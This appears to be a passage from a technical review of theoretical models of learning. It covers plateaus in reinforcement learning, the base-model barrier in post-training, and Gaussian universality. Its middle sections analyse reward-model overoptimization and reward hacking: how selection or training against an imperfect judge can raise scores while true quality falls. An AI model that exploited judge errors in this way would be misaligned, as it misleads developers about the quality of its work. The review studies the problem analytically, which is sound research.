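At a random start, each additional decision halves the signal. This causes a long plateau, which a perceptron trained on ordinary labels does not have. With η₁ = 1 and no penalty, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% takes about 200 episodes per dimension for T = 10 and about 110,000 for T = 20.

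Penalties make the first steps faster, but they also add noise after every failure. Solving the equation for T = 13 and η₁ = 1 gives these final accuracies per decision:

| Penalty η₂ | From a random start | From a start near the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 52% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

Between penalties of about 0.25 and 0.73, the equation has two stable end points. Patel and colleagues call this the *hybrid-hard* phase. They call regions with a single end point *easy*, even where that end point is poor. At a penalty of 0.3, a student that starts above about 61% accuracy improves to 91%, while one that starts lower ends at 52%. At penalties just below the hybrid-hard phase, training still succeeds but slows sharply.

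A more lenient reward shortens the plateau but lowers the student's final accuracy, because it also reinforces wrong decisions in successful episodes. If 10 correct decisions out of 13 are enough, a random student succeeds in 4.6% of episodes, compared with 0.012% if all 13 must be correct. Patel and colleagues found this speed-accuracy trade-off in their equations and in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, where agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents with four but eventually did better. In Pong, agents that had to survive longer to earn a reward also learned more slowly. Some later overtook the others, but those with the longest episodes had not done so when training ended.

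Patel and colleagues did not test the model on language models. The model also omits a central feature of text generation, since the student's decisions do not affect its later inputs.

### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) restores that feature. Its model generates a response of T tokens, choosing each from k options based on the prompt and the tokens so far. Training changes only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Each prompt has one correct response, and some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct next token at least γ above the alternatives. The reward is 1 for the complete correct response and 0 otherwise.

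Suppose the base model, the one that exists before reinforcement learning, gives the correct response to a prompt with probability p. On such prompts, a variant of policy gradient reaches an error of ε after about

(1/p + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, up to logarithms. If p is 1%, the first term is 100. If the model can only guess, the term is kᵀ, which for 32 options and 128 tokens exceeds 10^192.

The error over all prompts depends on the *likelihood quantile*, the success probability that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A base model that succeeds with probability p = 1% on 95% of prompts and guesses on the rest can reach an error of about 5% with few queries, but going much lower takes exponentially many. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other method avoids this in the worst case. They also prove that better pre-training does not help in general. If the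 labelled examples are too few for supervised learning to reach an error of ε, there are tasks on which every pre-training method leaves the likelihood quantile at ε no better than guessing.

A *process reward* checks the response after each token, so the model can try options one token at a time. This reduces the worst-case factor from kᵀ to about Tk, which is 4,096 in the example. It assumes the checker is always right about partial responses. In a synthetic experiment of this size, 4 of the 32 types of prompt started with success probabilities below 10^(−12). Training on final outcomes left all four near zero, while process rewards raised their average success probability.

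The language-model evidence is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, its post-trained version. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but both models were at zero at the lowest quantiles. This is consistent with the barrier, but 64 samples cannot distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. The comparison is also between two finished models rather than a controlled run with outcome rewards.

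### Two accounts of why the starting model matters

In both models, the amount of training needed is roughly inversely proportional to the initial success probability, and feedback on intermediate steps makes most of that training unnecessary. The models differ in what makes a good starting point.

In the RL perceptron, one hidden direction governs every decision, so a success on any input helps on all of them. Starting with a better policy saves time because most of the training is spent on the first gains in accuracy. With T = 20 and no penalty, going from 50% to 60% accuracy takes about 95% of the episodes needed to reach 90%. With a penalty, the starting policy can also determine which final policy training reaches.

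In the base model barrier, success on some prompts need not help with others. A model can therefore have high average accuracy but still fail on a few prompts, and further training on the prompts it can already solve does not help with those. A developer would need labelled examples or process rewards for the unsolved prompts.

Which account fits depends on how much the hard problems share with the easy ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where they share a lot, in which a small transformer already knows each single step and has to learn to chain steps together. When only the final answer is rewarded, the gradient for a nearly random model is exponentially small beyond a critical number of steps. Training on a mixture of lengths gets past this point if the lengths are closely spaced, because progress on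 each length makes the next one learnable. With large gaps between lengths, the model stays on long plateaus. The RL perceptron leads to similar advice, since its optimal episode length grows during training.

Huang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths, and report that reinforcement learning runs on real models also support the mechanism. Despite the worst-case barrier, a language model may therefore learn to solve problems it almost never solves at first, if the training set contains enough problems of intermediate difficulty that require the same skills.

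## Modelling selection by an imperfect judge

A developer can use a judge, such as a reward model or another language model, without training the policy on its scores. In *best-of-k* sampling, the policy samples k answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. As k grows, the winning score rises, but the winner's true quality may eventually fall, which is called *overoptimization*. The previous section's linear Gaussian model cannot produce this decline.

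### When independent errors do harm

Suppose answer quality is Gaussian with variance 1, and the judge's score is quality plus independent Gaussian error with variance v. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.5·√(1 + v). Quality and error contribute to this excess in proportion to their variances, so quality contributes a fraction 1/(1 + v). The selected answer's quality is therefore on average 2.5/√(1 + v) above the mean, which is about 1.8 for v = 1 and 0.8 for v = 9. With v = 9, its score is on average 7.9 above the mean, which greatly exaggerates the improvement in quality.

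Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality can never fall in this model, because it is always the same fraction of the score, which rises with the number of samples. More samples therefore help even when the Gaussian judge is very noisy.

Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose the judge scores 99% of answers perfectly but gives a random 1% a bonus much larger than any difference in quality. The bonuses also vary so widely in size that the largest wins regardless of quality. If any answer gets a bonus, the winner is on average no better than a random answer. The gain in quality is therefore 0.99ᵏ times what a perfect judge would achieve.

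| Samples k | Gaussian error, variance 1 | Gaussian error, variance 9 | Rare bonus of widely varying size | Rare bonus of exactly 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The judge that makes rare errors is better than either Gaussian judge with 20 samples, but it is useless with 1,000 if the bonuses vary widely.

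The last column shows that a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) is too general. The theorem states that under best-of-k, any bounded true reward either moves in one direction as k grows or reverses exactly once, which would make the best k easy to find. But when every bonus is exactly 10, quality rises, falls and then rises again, because with enough samples many answers have the bonus and the judge picks the one with the highest quality. Capping quality at ±5 to make it bounded would not change the numbers. The conclusion does hold if average quality, as a function of the score, has at most one turning point.

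### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the general form of the rare-error problem. Developers usually train a policy with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model, partly to limit the damage from errors in the reward. The paper proves that this protection can fail completely when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x.

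For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A policy can move 1% of its probability to answers with errors above 1,000. This raises the average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Moving 0.001% of the probability to answers with errors above a million also raises the score by at least 10, at a divergence of 0.0003. With Gaussian errors of variance 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50. The policy's other answers are unchanged, so its average quality barely changes.

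Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of quality. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by

exp(score/β) = exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β).

Under independence, the second factor does not affect the distribution of quality, so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) always gives higher average quality.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for random strings were approximately Gaussian, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best input they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible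 inputs, and the tests measured scores rather than errors, but the results provide no evidence that heavy tails explain overoptimization in these models.

Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that errors depend on quality. They give an example in which quality is Gaussian with variance 1, and the judge is exactly right about answers more than one standard deviation from average but adds Gaussian error of variance 4 to all the others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre answers with lucky errors. At still higher thresholds the average recovers slowly towards 1. (Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but among the misjudged answers a very high score favours those with quality near 1.)

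### A judge with its own idea of the right answer

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) solves a teacher-student model in which the judge's error is systematic. The student learns a target weight vector by Bayesian linear regression, starting with a Gaussian prior over the weights and updating it on noisy examples. For a new input, the student then has a Gaussian distribution over answers, with mean m and variance s². In the high-dimensional limit, with more examples than dimensions and little label noise, the renormalized penalty from the section on fully trained students determines both m and s².

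The student draws k answers from this distribution. The judge is a second weight vector, which may differ from the target. Let y\* be the target's output for the input and j the judge's. The judge gives an answer y the score −(y − j)², and the procedure selects one of the k answers with probability proportional to exp(score/T). At temperature T = 0 this is best-of-k, and at very high T the choice is nearly uniform. The error is the average squared distance between the selected answer and y\*.

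The table shows the model's error at T = 0 for one input. The student's answers are centred on the target (m = y\*) with s = 1, and the answer the judge scores highest differs from the target by b.

| Samples k | Perfect judge | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
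| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

**A perfect judge.** The chance that a sample lands within a small distance r of the target is proportional to r, so the closest of k samples is typically at a distance of order 1/k. Squaring gives an error that falls as 1/k². Halder and Pehlevan's full formula for large k is

error = (πs²/k²)·exp((m − y\*)²/s²).

A biased student needs more samples than an unbiased one to reach the same error. If its mean is two standard deviations from the target, its error is 55 times as large at the same k.

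**A poor judge.** With unlimited samples, one of them lands exactly on the judge's favourite answer, so the error is b². For large but finite k, Halder and Pehlevan's general result gives, in this example,

error = b² + (1/2 − b²)·2π·exp(b²)/k².

When b is above about 0.71, the second term is negative. The error then approaches its final value from below, so some finite k must give a lower error than unlimited samples. For b = 1 and b = 2, the best number of samples is two. A judge with b = 2 is slightly useful at k = 2 but does serious harm at k = 10.

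**The temperature.** With unlimited samples, the selected answer again has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is (1 − p)m + p·j and its variance is (1 − p)s², where p = 2s²/(T + 2s²) is the weight on the judge. The error is therefore

[(1 − p)(m − y\*) + p(j − y\*)]² + (1 − p)s².

Lowering T raises p, which reduces the scatter of the student's answers but adds more of the judge's bias b. For b = 2, the best temperature is 14, which gives an error of 0.94, compared with 4 at T = 0. For b = 1, the best temperature is 2, which gives an error of 0.75. If b is below 0.71, T = 0 is best.

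**The best judge.** The same formula explains why the judge with the lowest error can differ from the target. At any temperature above zero, some of the student's bias remains after selection. A judge that errs in the opposite direction can cancel it. The first term is zero when

j − y\* = −(T/2s²)(m − y\*).

When s = 1 and T = 4, and the student's answers are on average 0.1 too low, the best judge favours an answer 0.2 too high. Designing such a judge would require knowing the student's bias.

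Most of this does not depend on the Gaussian assumptions. For any distribution of answers, any loss and any reward with finite moments, Halder and Pehlevan find that at high temperature selection changes the average loss by approximately

(1 − 1/k)·Cov(loss, reward)/T + (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k)·Cov(loss, (reward − mean reward)²)/(2T²).

The first term is negative if better answers tend to get higher rewards, and by itself it would make more samples and a lower temperature always better. The second is positive if the worst answers tend to get unusual rewards, whether high or low. It is zero at k = 2 and grows with k, so a gain at small k can become a loss at larger k. The best values of k and T can therefore differ between two judges with the same correlation between reward and quality.

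In this model, with a perfect judge, plenty of data and a broad prior, doubling the number of sampled answers k cuts the error to a quarter, while doubling the training set hardly changes it. The advantage of sampling more answers shrinks as the noise in the task grows. With an imperfect judge, once k is large, neither more samples nor more training data can bring the error at T = 0 below b².

### Tests on language models

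Halder and Pehlevan tested these predictions on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They sampled solutions from six open models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Two other models judged the solutions. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general language model, rated each one from 0 to 10. The second judge was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model trained to check each step of a mathematical argument.

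The step-checking judge raised Llama's accuracy from 77% to 87%, while Mistral as the judge raised it by only about 1 percentage point. With Mistral, accuracy was highest at a finite number of samples and an intermediate selection temperature. A more detailed prompt made Mistral a better judge and lowered the best temperature, as the model predicts. With the step-checking judge at T = 0, errors kept falling almost steadily as k grew.

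The decline with the step-checking judge roughly followed a power law, but not 1/k². Halder and Pehlevan explain this by extending their theory so that the density of the student's answers at distance r from the target is proportional to r^β. The error under a perfect judge then falls as k^(−2/(1+β)), which is 1/k² for β = 0 and 1/k for β = 1. Because they chose β to fit the curves, the fit does not test the exponent.

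GSM8K answers are right or wrong rather than near or far, so there may be a simpler explanation. If a model solves a problem with probability q per attempt, a perfect judge leaves an error of (1 − q)ᵏ. Averaged over many problems, some with q close to zero, this error can also look like a power law. If every problem had q = 0.77, a perfect judge would need only five samples to reach 99.9% accuracy. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that the model almost never solves some problems, that the judge makes mistakes, or both. Halder and Pehlevan describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative. It supports the idea that a weak judge has a best k and a best temperature, but a developer could not calculate either from the formulas.

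### Measured overoptimization curves

In the standard experiment on overoptimization, by Gao and colleagues, a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human raters. Its choices between pairs of answers served as training data for smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score. With D as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the curves they fitted were

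gold score = D·(A − B·D) for best-of-k,

gold score = D·(A − B·log D) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-k curve, chosen using data up to k = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), correctly predicted the results up to k = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10).

The Gaussian model accounts for the first term. For large k, its gain is about √2·ρ·D, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality, so it predicts A = √2·ρ and B = 0. Gao and colleagues attribute the B term to strong optimization producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They estimated both constants from the curves and found that B fell smoothly as the reward model grew, but no theory predicted its value.

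Later work found the same rise and fall with other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it for reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization and selection among samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to direct preference optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The curve fitted well, but the best-of-k form, a quadratic in D, had a similar error. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

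The theories differ more clearly in where the decline ends. With independent heavy-tailed errors, quality returns to that of the original policy. In Halder and Pehlevan's model, it settles at the quality of the answer the judge scores highest, which can be much lower than the original policy's. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, quality falls without limit. Experiments that continue well past the peak could help distinguish these cases.

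In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how the highest achievable quality depends on M, the number of comparisons in the judge's training data. In their model, each answer has an independent Gaussian quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the judge knows nothing about the rest. The gain therefore cannot exceed that from picking the best of 2M answers, which is about √(2·log(2M)) standard deviations. A KL divergence of K separately limits the gain to √(2K). Comparisons thus have sharply diminishing returns, and a KL divergence much larger than log M brings no further benefit.

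They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and each judge selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest judge, trained on noiseless comparisons, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. When the comparisons were noisy, log M fitted this judge's results slightly better than √(log M). For the larger judges with noiseless comparisons, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

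These results support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but they don't test the constants, because Aouad and colleagues fitted both the slope and the intercept of each line. At M = 300,000 the theoretical limit is about 5.2 standard deviations, while even a perfect judge gains only about 3.8 from 8,192 Gaussian samples. The results don't test the mechanism either. The test answers never appeared in the training comparisons, so the judges must have generalized from similar answers, and the model leaves out such generalization almost entirely. The theory also doesn't predict a decline in quality, because its judge scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, and with such a judge, allowing more optimization never lowers average quality. Overoptimization therefore requires a judge whose scores are wrong on average for some of the answers that selection favours.

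Both experiments measure quality with another reward model. A gold model trained on biased raters' choices shares their bias, so the gold score can keep rising while the answers get worse by the standard the raters were meant to apply. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The measured peak shows where the small model's score and the gold score stop rising together, and true quality may have started to fall earlier.

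## Checking the assumption of Gaussian inputs

Almost every calculation so far assumes Gaussian inputs, and the results can depend on this assumption. For example, when a judge's errors were rare and large instead of Gaussian, drawing more samples eventually lowered the quality of the selected answer. Pixels and the internal features of a language model are not exactly Gaussian, so anyone who builds a solvable model needs to know when the assumption is harmless.

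Gaussian inputs make the calculations possible because a few overlaps then determine the joint distribution of the weighted sums w·x and w\*·x. These sums can be nearly Gaussian even if x isn't. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian unless a few of them dominate. For example, if x has 1,000 independent components that are each +1 or −1, and the weights are of similar size, a histogram of w·x looks like a bell curve.

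### When only the mean and covariance matter

*Gaussian universality* is the finding that, for some students, the error in high dimensions stays the same if one replaces the inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved it for two-layer networks with random fixed features. The network's d inputs are Gaussian, but each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a random weighted sum of them, so the features that reach the output layer are not. In the high-dimensional limit, the training and generalization errors equal those of a student with the features

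μ₀ + μ₁·(the unit's weighted sum) + μ₂·(independent Gaussian noise).

The three constants depend on the activation function and are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30 for ReLU units. The nonlinear part of each unit therefore acts as noise, and the network learns only the linear part of the target.

The theorem requires the numbers of examples, hidden units and input dimensions to grow in proportion. The loss must be smooth and convex, the penalty on the weights must be strongly convex, and the activation must be an odd function such as tanh. Hu and Lu expect the result to hold more widely. In their simulations with ReLU units, which are not odd, the errors were already close to the prediction with 200 dimensions and 600 examples. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) extends the result to networks with several layers of random features.

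Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, dropped the requirement of a convex loss. They proved that the lowest achievable training loss depends only on the inputs' mean and covariance if at least one weight vector w that minimizes the loss makes w·x approximately Gaussian for a new input x. When the components of x are independent, this condition means that no single weight is large. The central limit theorem isn't enough to prove this result, because the trained weights depend on the training inputs, and on those inputs w·x usually isn't Gaussian even when x is. Extending the result to the generalization error requires further conditions.

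They also give an example where universality fails without the condition. Suppose every input is +1 or −1, the student's weight vector w has length 1, and the loss is zero when w·x is 1 or −1 and positive otherwise. A student that puts all its weight on one input always has zero loss. With Gaussian inputs of the same mean and covariance, and enough examples per dimension, every student's loss stays well above zero.

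Gaussian universality holds most broadly when the labels are random. In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) found that with a vanishing regularization penalty, the minimum training loss does not even depend on the covariance of the inputs, and that this holds on a broad range of real datasets. This supports applying the perceptron's capacity of two random labels per weight to real features, as in the calculation of what soft labels reveal.

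### Learning curves on real images

When labels are informative, the Gaussian assumption is easiest to justify for ridge regression. The learned weights depend on the training data only through the sample covariance and the average product of inputs and labels, and the squared error on new inputs also depends only on averages of this kind. Random matrix theory shows that these quantities behave similarly for many input distributions.

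In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) tested the Gaussian assumption on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). They used all 70,000 images in each dataset to estimate the covariance of the features and the correlation between each feature and the label, then put both into the replica equations. The predicted squared error closely followed the measured curves, including the double-descent peak. This worked for raw pixels and random features on MNIST, and for features from a network trained on the task on Fashion-MNIST.

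The covariance alone was not enough, because computing the correlations requires labels for the whole dataset. The prediction also became less accurate as the training set approached the size of the full dataset, because the theory treats the labels as an exact linear function of some set of features. The predicted error therefore eventually falls to zero, while the real error does not.

When error was measured as the rate of wrong classifications, the theory's predictions were clearly wrong, even with the same Fashion-MNIST features. They were also wrong for logistic regression trained to tell animals from other objects in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But they were correct for logistic regression on artificial images from a generative network trained on CIFAR-10, with labels from another network. A modeller who validates a Gaussian theory on synthetic images could therefore easily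 trust it too much.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, start from the covariance of the raw pixels instead of the features. Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed and usually infinite set of features, and very wide networks with fixed features are a special case. For Gaussian inputs and a kernel that varies slowly over the data, the features that matter are Hermite polynomials of the principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary independently. The kernel learns polynomials with a high value of

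c_k × (the product of the variances of the components in the polynomial)

from fewer examples. Here k is the polynomial's degree, c_k depends on the kernel, and a squared component counts twice.

The order of learning depends on the variances of the input components as well as the degree of the function. For example, suppose a Gaussian kernel is applied to inputs whose two leading components each have variance 0.2, in units of the kernel's squared width. The product of these components has priority 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A linear function of a component with variance 0.01 has priority 0.01, so the kernel learns the product first.

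The predictions closely matched measured learning curves on CIFAR-5m (synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (images of house numbers) and a low-resolution ImageNet. The targets included real distinctions, such as vehicles versus animals. For artificial polynomial targets, Karkada and colleagues also predicted how many examples are needed to bring the squared error down to 0.5, including the constant factor. They needed 80,000 labelled images to estimate how much of each polynomial the target contains, so the method explains a learning curve but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

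Some kernels first required rescaling every image to the same length and partly evening out the variances. Agreement was worse on MNIST's simple digits than on complex photographs, perhaps because each component of a photograph combines more independent influences. It was worst on a table of mushroom properties, whose leading components are clearly not Gaussian.

### Two classes with the same mean and covariance

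The Gaussian prediction can fail completely. In one example, every input in class A consists of 1,000 independent coordinates that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, while the coordinates in class B are independent standard normal numbers. Both classes have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, so a Gaussian surrogate makes them identical and predicts that no student can beat chance, even though a student could tell them apart by checking whether the coordinates are all +1 or −1.

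The average fourth power of the coordinates separates the classes almost perfectly. It is exactly 1 in class A. In class B, the fourth power of a single coordinate has mean 3 and standard deviation 9.8, so the average over 1,000 coordinates has mean 3 and standard deviation of about 0.3. A cutoff at 2 misclassifies fewer than one input in a thousand.

Whether the surrogate misleads depends on the student. A linear classifier that spreads its weights over all the coordinates does no better than chance, as the surrogate predicts, because w·x is close to Gaussian in both classes. A linear classifier that uses only the first coordinate, which is again the case of a single large weight, is right 67% of the time if it assigns values above 0.99 to class A. A network that can compute fourth powers has no such limit. A Gaussian model is therefore weak evidence that a nonlinear student cannot learn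 something, such as a supervisor's characteristic error.

### Where the Gaussian prediction breaks down

**Non-Gaussian inputs along the learned direction.** A student's weights vary from one training set to another. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, split its output on a new input x into two parts,

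output ≈ w̄·x + αz,

where w̄ is the average weight vector over training sets, z is independent Gaussian noise and α is the size of the fluctuations. Only the first part can be non-Gaussian. That is a serious restriction in classification, because a direction worth learning often separates the classes, and a histogram of the inputs along it then has two humps.

Squared loss is an exception because, for a linear target, the error depends only on the inputs' mean and covariance, even when the output is far from Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues demonstrated this with two-humped inputs in 30 dimensions and 50 training examples. A Gaussian surrogate with the same mean and covariance predicted the error correctly for squared loss, but not once they mixed in some absolute-error loss. It also mispredicted classification performance on MNIST. Their own theory keeps the non-Gaussian part, but it relies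 on a conjectured extension of a theorem for Gaussian inputs.

Real data often form clusters, such as topics or types of object. According to *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a single Gaussian with the right covariance gives the wrong error if the target is correlated with the positions of the clusters or if the clusters have different covariances. In *Are Gaussian data all you need* (2023), the training loss on images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 matched the Gaussian prediction when a random target supplied the labels, but real labels are usually correlated with the clusters. Giving each cluster its own Gaussian helps, but Wen and colleagues cite work in which even this gives the wrong generalization error.

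Heavy-tailed inputs whose lengths vary widely can break the Gaussian prediction even for squared loss. Suppose that half the inputs are zero and the other half are Gaussian with variance 2 in every direction. The overall covariance is the same as for standard Gaussian inputs. With 1.5 noiseless examples per dimension, least squares on the Gaussian surrogate recovers a linear target exactly. On the real inputs, the zero examples carry no information, which leaves only 0.75 useful examples per dimension, so the student fails to recover a quarter of the target's squared length. The universality theorems exclude such cases by requiring light tails or inputs of nearly constant length.

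The theorem of Hu and Lu requires the number of examples to be proportional to the input dimension d. Wen and colleagues study the same kind of random-feature network with about d² examples and d² hidden units. At this scale the student can learn quadratic functions. If the target depends on one hidden direction u, the student's output contains a multiple of (u·x)² − 1, which is strongly skewed however large d is.

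They compared this target with a random polynomial of the same degrees that depends on all the directions. The Gaussian surrogate makes the same prediction for both. In simulations with 50 dimensions and 1,250 examples, this prediction was accurate for the random polynomial under every loss, but for the target with one hidden direction it was accurate only when both the training loss and the measure of test error were quadratic. The raw inputs here were exactly Gaussian, so the failure came entirely from the features. Wen and colleagues fix the theory by keeping the component along u exact and replacing only the rest with Gaussian variables.

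Reward learning often combines the three choices that together make the Gaussian assumption fail: a target with one hidden direction, a logistic loss, and a measure of how often the model ranks answers wrongly. Oliveira and Paquette's theory of weak-to-strong generalization also replaces random features with Gaussian ones, but it uses squared error throughout, for which the replacement is much safer.

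Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that networks use the mean and covariance first and finer statistics later in training. They fitted a separate Gaussian to each class of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on images sampled from these Gaussians. For about the first 50 steps, this network classified real images as accurately as one trained on real images, but after that it was less accurate. A network trained on images from a generative network for each class matched the one trained on real images for about 1,000 steps, and a network trained on the more realistic CIFAR-5m images matched it for about 2,000.

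When a perceptron is trained on two rectangular clusters, its weights first point along the difference between the class means, then turn to account for the covariance within each class, and finally respond to fourth-order statistics, which bring them closer to the ideal boundary. Refinetti and colleagues report the same order of learning in networks already pretrained on ImageNet. A Gaussian model may therefore describe fine-tuning well at the start but badly by the end. Even the early match required a Gaussian model with a separate mean and covariance for every class.

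### Information exponents beyond Gaussian inputs

The sample counts for single-index models depend more on the Gaussian assumption than ridge learning curves do, because the information exponent depends on the distribution of z = w\*·x. For Gaussian inputs, the link z³ − 3z has exponent 3 because its correlation with z, E[z⁴] − 3, is zero. If w\* picks out a single input coordinate that is always +1 or −1, z³ equals z and the link is −2z. The labels then correlate directly with that coordinate, and a Hebbian student that would never find the direction with Gaussian inputs finds it (with its sign reversed) from order d examples.

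If w\* instead spreads evenly over 1,000 such inputs, E[z⁴] − 3 is only −0.002. The exponent is formally 1, but the signal is so weak that the problem is almost as hard as in the Gaussian case. A modeller therefore has to check how Gaussian the inputs are along the hidden direction rather than in general.

If the link f is increasing, z and f(z) are positively correlated for any input distribution, so the labels correlate with the inputs at first order. The link is increasing if raters are more likely to prefer an answer the better it is. If the reward is also linear, learning from their comparisons avoids the long initial search even when the features aren't Gaussian. The Hebbian sum may still point partly in a wrong direction.

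Unequal input variances also change the length of the search. If the hidden direction accounts for a fraction f of the inputs' total variance, the output of a random linear student typically has a correlation of about √f with z. With equal variances in 1,000 dimensions, the correlation is about 0.03. A direction with 10% of the variance gives 0.32 and shortens the search, while one with a millionth of the variance gives 0.001 and lengthens it. Yao and colleagues relied on the hidden direction having high variance when they started their student along the direction of largest variance.

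The order of learning changes accordingly. Karkada and colleagues trained feature-learning networks to fit single Hermite polynomials, with either Gaussian inputs or CIFAR-5m images. Training time was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the kernel priority, which depends on the input variances as well as the polynomial's degree.

One can redefine the exponent for some other distributions. *Symmetric Single Index Learning* (Zweig and Bruna, 2023) studies networks whose output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. The inputs are points on a circle, distributed like the eigenvalues of a random unitary matrix, and sums of powers of the inputs replace the individual inputs. The exponent is the lowest power in the link function's power series, and together with the starting overlap it again controls the bound on training time. This definition works because the sums satisfy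 an identity like the one for Hermite polynomials, and a general distribution has no such identity.

### A test with matched moments

The experiment of Refinetti and colleagues suggests a practical test that needs no theory:

1. Collect the features on which the student trains, from many more examples than there are features.
2. Estimate their mean and covariance. If the target is a score, include it as one more variable. If the labels are classes, estimate the moments separately for each class.
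3. Draw Gaussian features with these moments, and train the same student on them with the same loss, number of examples and number of steps.
4. Compare the errors over several random samples, at every training time and dataset size of interest.

The second step needs a lot of data. With ten examples per dimension, the estimated variances range from 0.47 to 1.73 even when the true variance is 1 in every direction. With a hundred, they range from 0.81 to 1.21. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so a hundred examples per dimension means about 410,000 texts. The texts need no labels if the test uses one overall covariance and an artificial target.

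Refinetti and colleagues tested the surrogate student on real inputs, which shows whether the mean and covariance contain everything the student has used so far. A check of a theoretical learning curve should instead test the surrogate on Gaussian inputs, because the theory predicts its error on those inputs.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, the relevant input is the difference between two answers' features. Subtracting two independent draws of a feature halves its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, so the differences are usually closer to Gaussian than the features are.

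A pass applies only to the student, loss and dataset size tested. For example, Loureiro and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST features would pass for squared error but fail for classification error. A partial check that takes less compute follows from the formula of Yaakoubi and colleagues. The researcher trains several linear students on separate samples, averages their outputs on each new input and plots a histogram of the averages. If the histogram has two humps or a long tail, it is unsafe to rely on the Gaussian prediction for any loss except squared loss.

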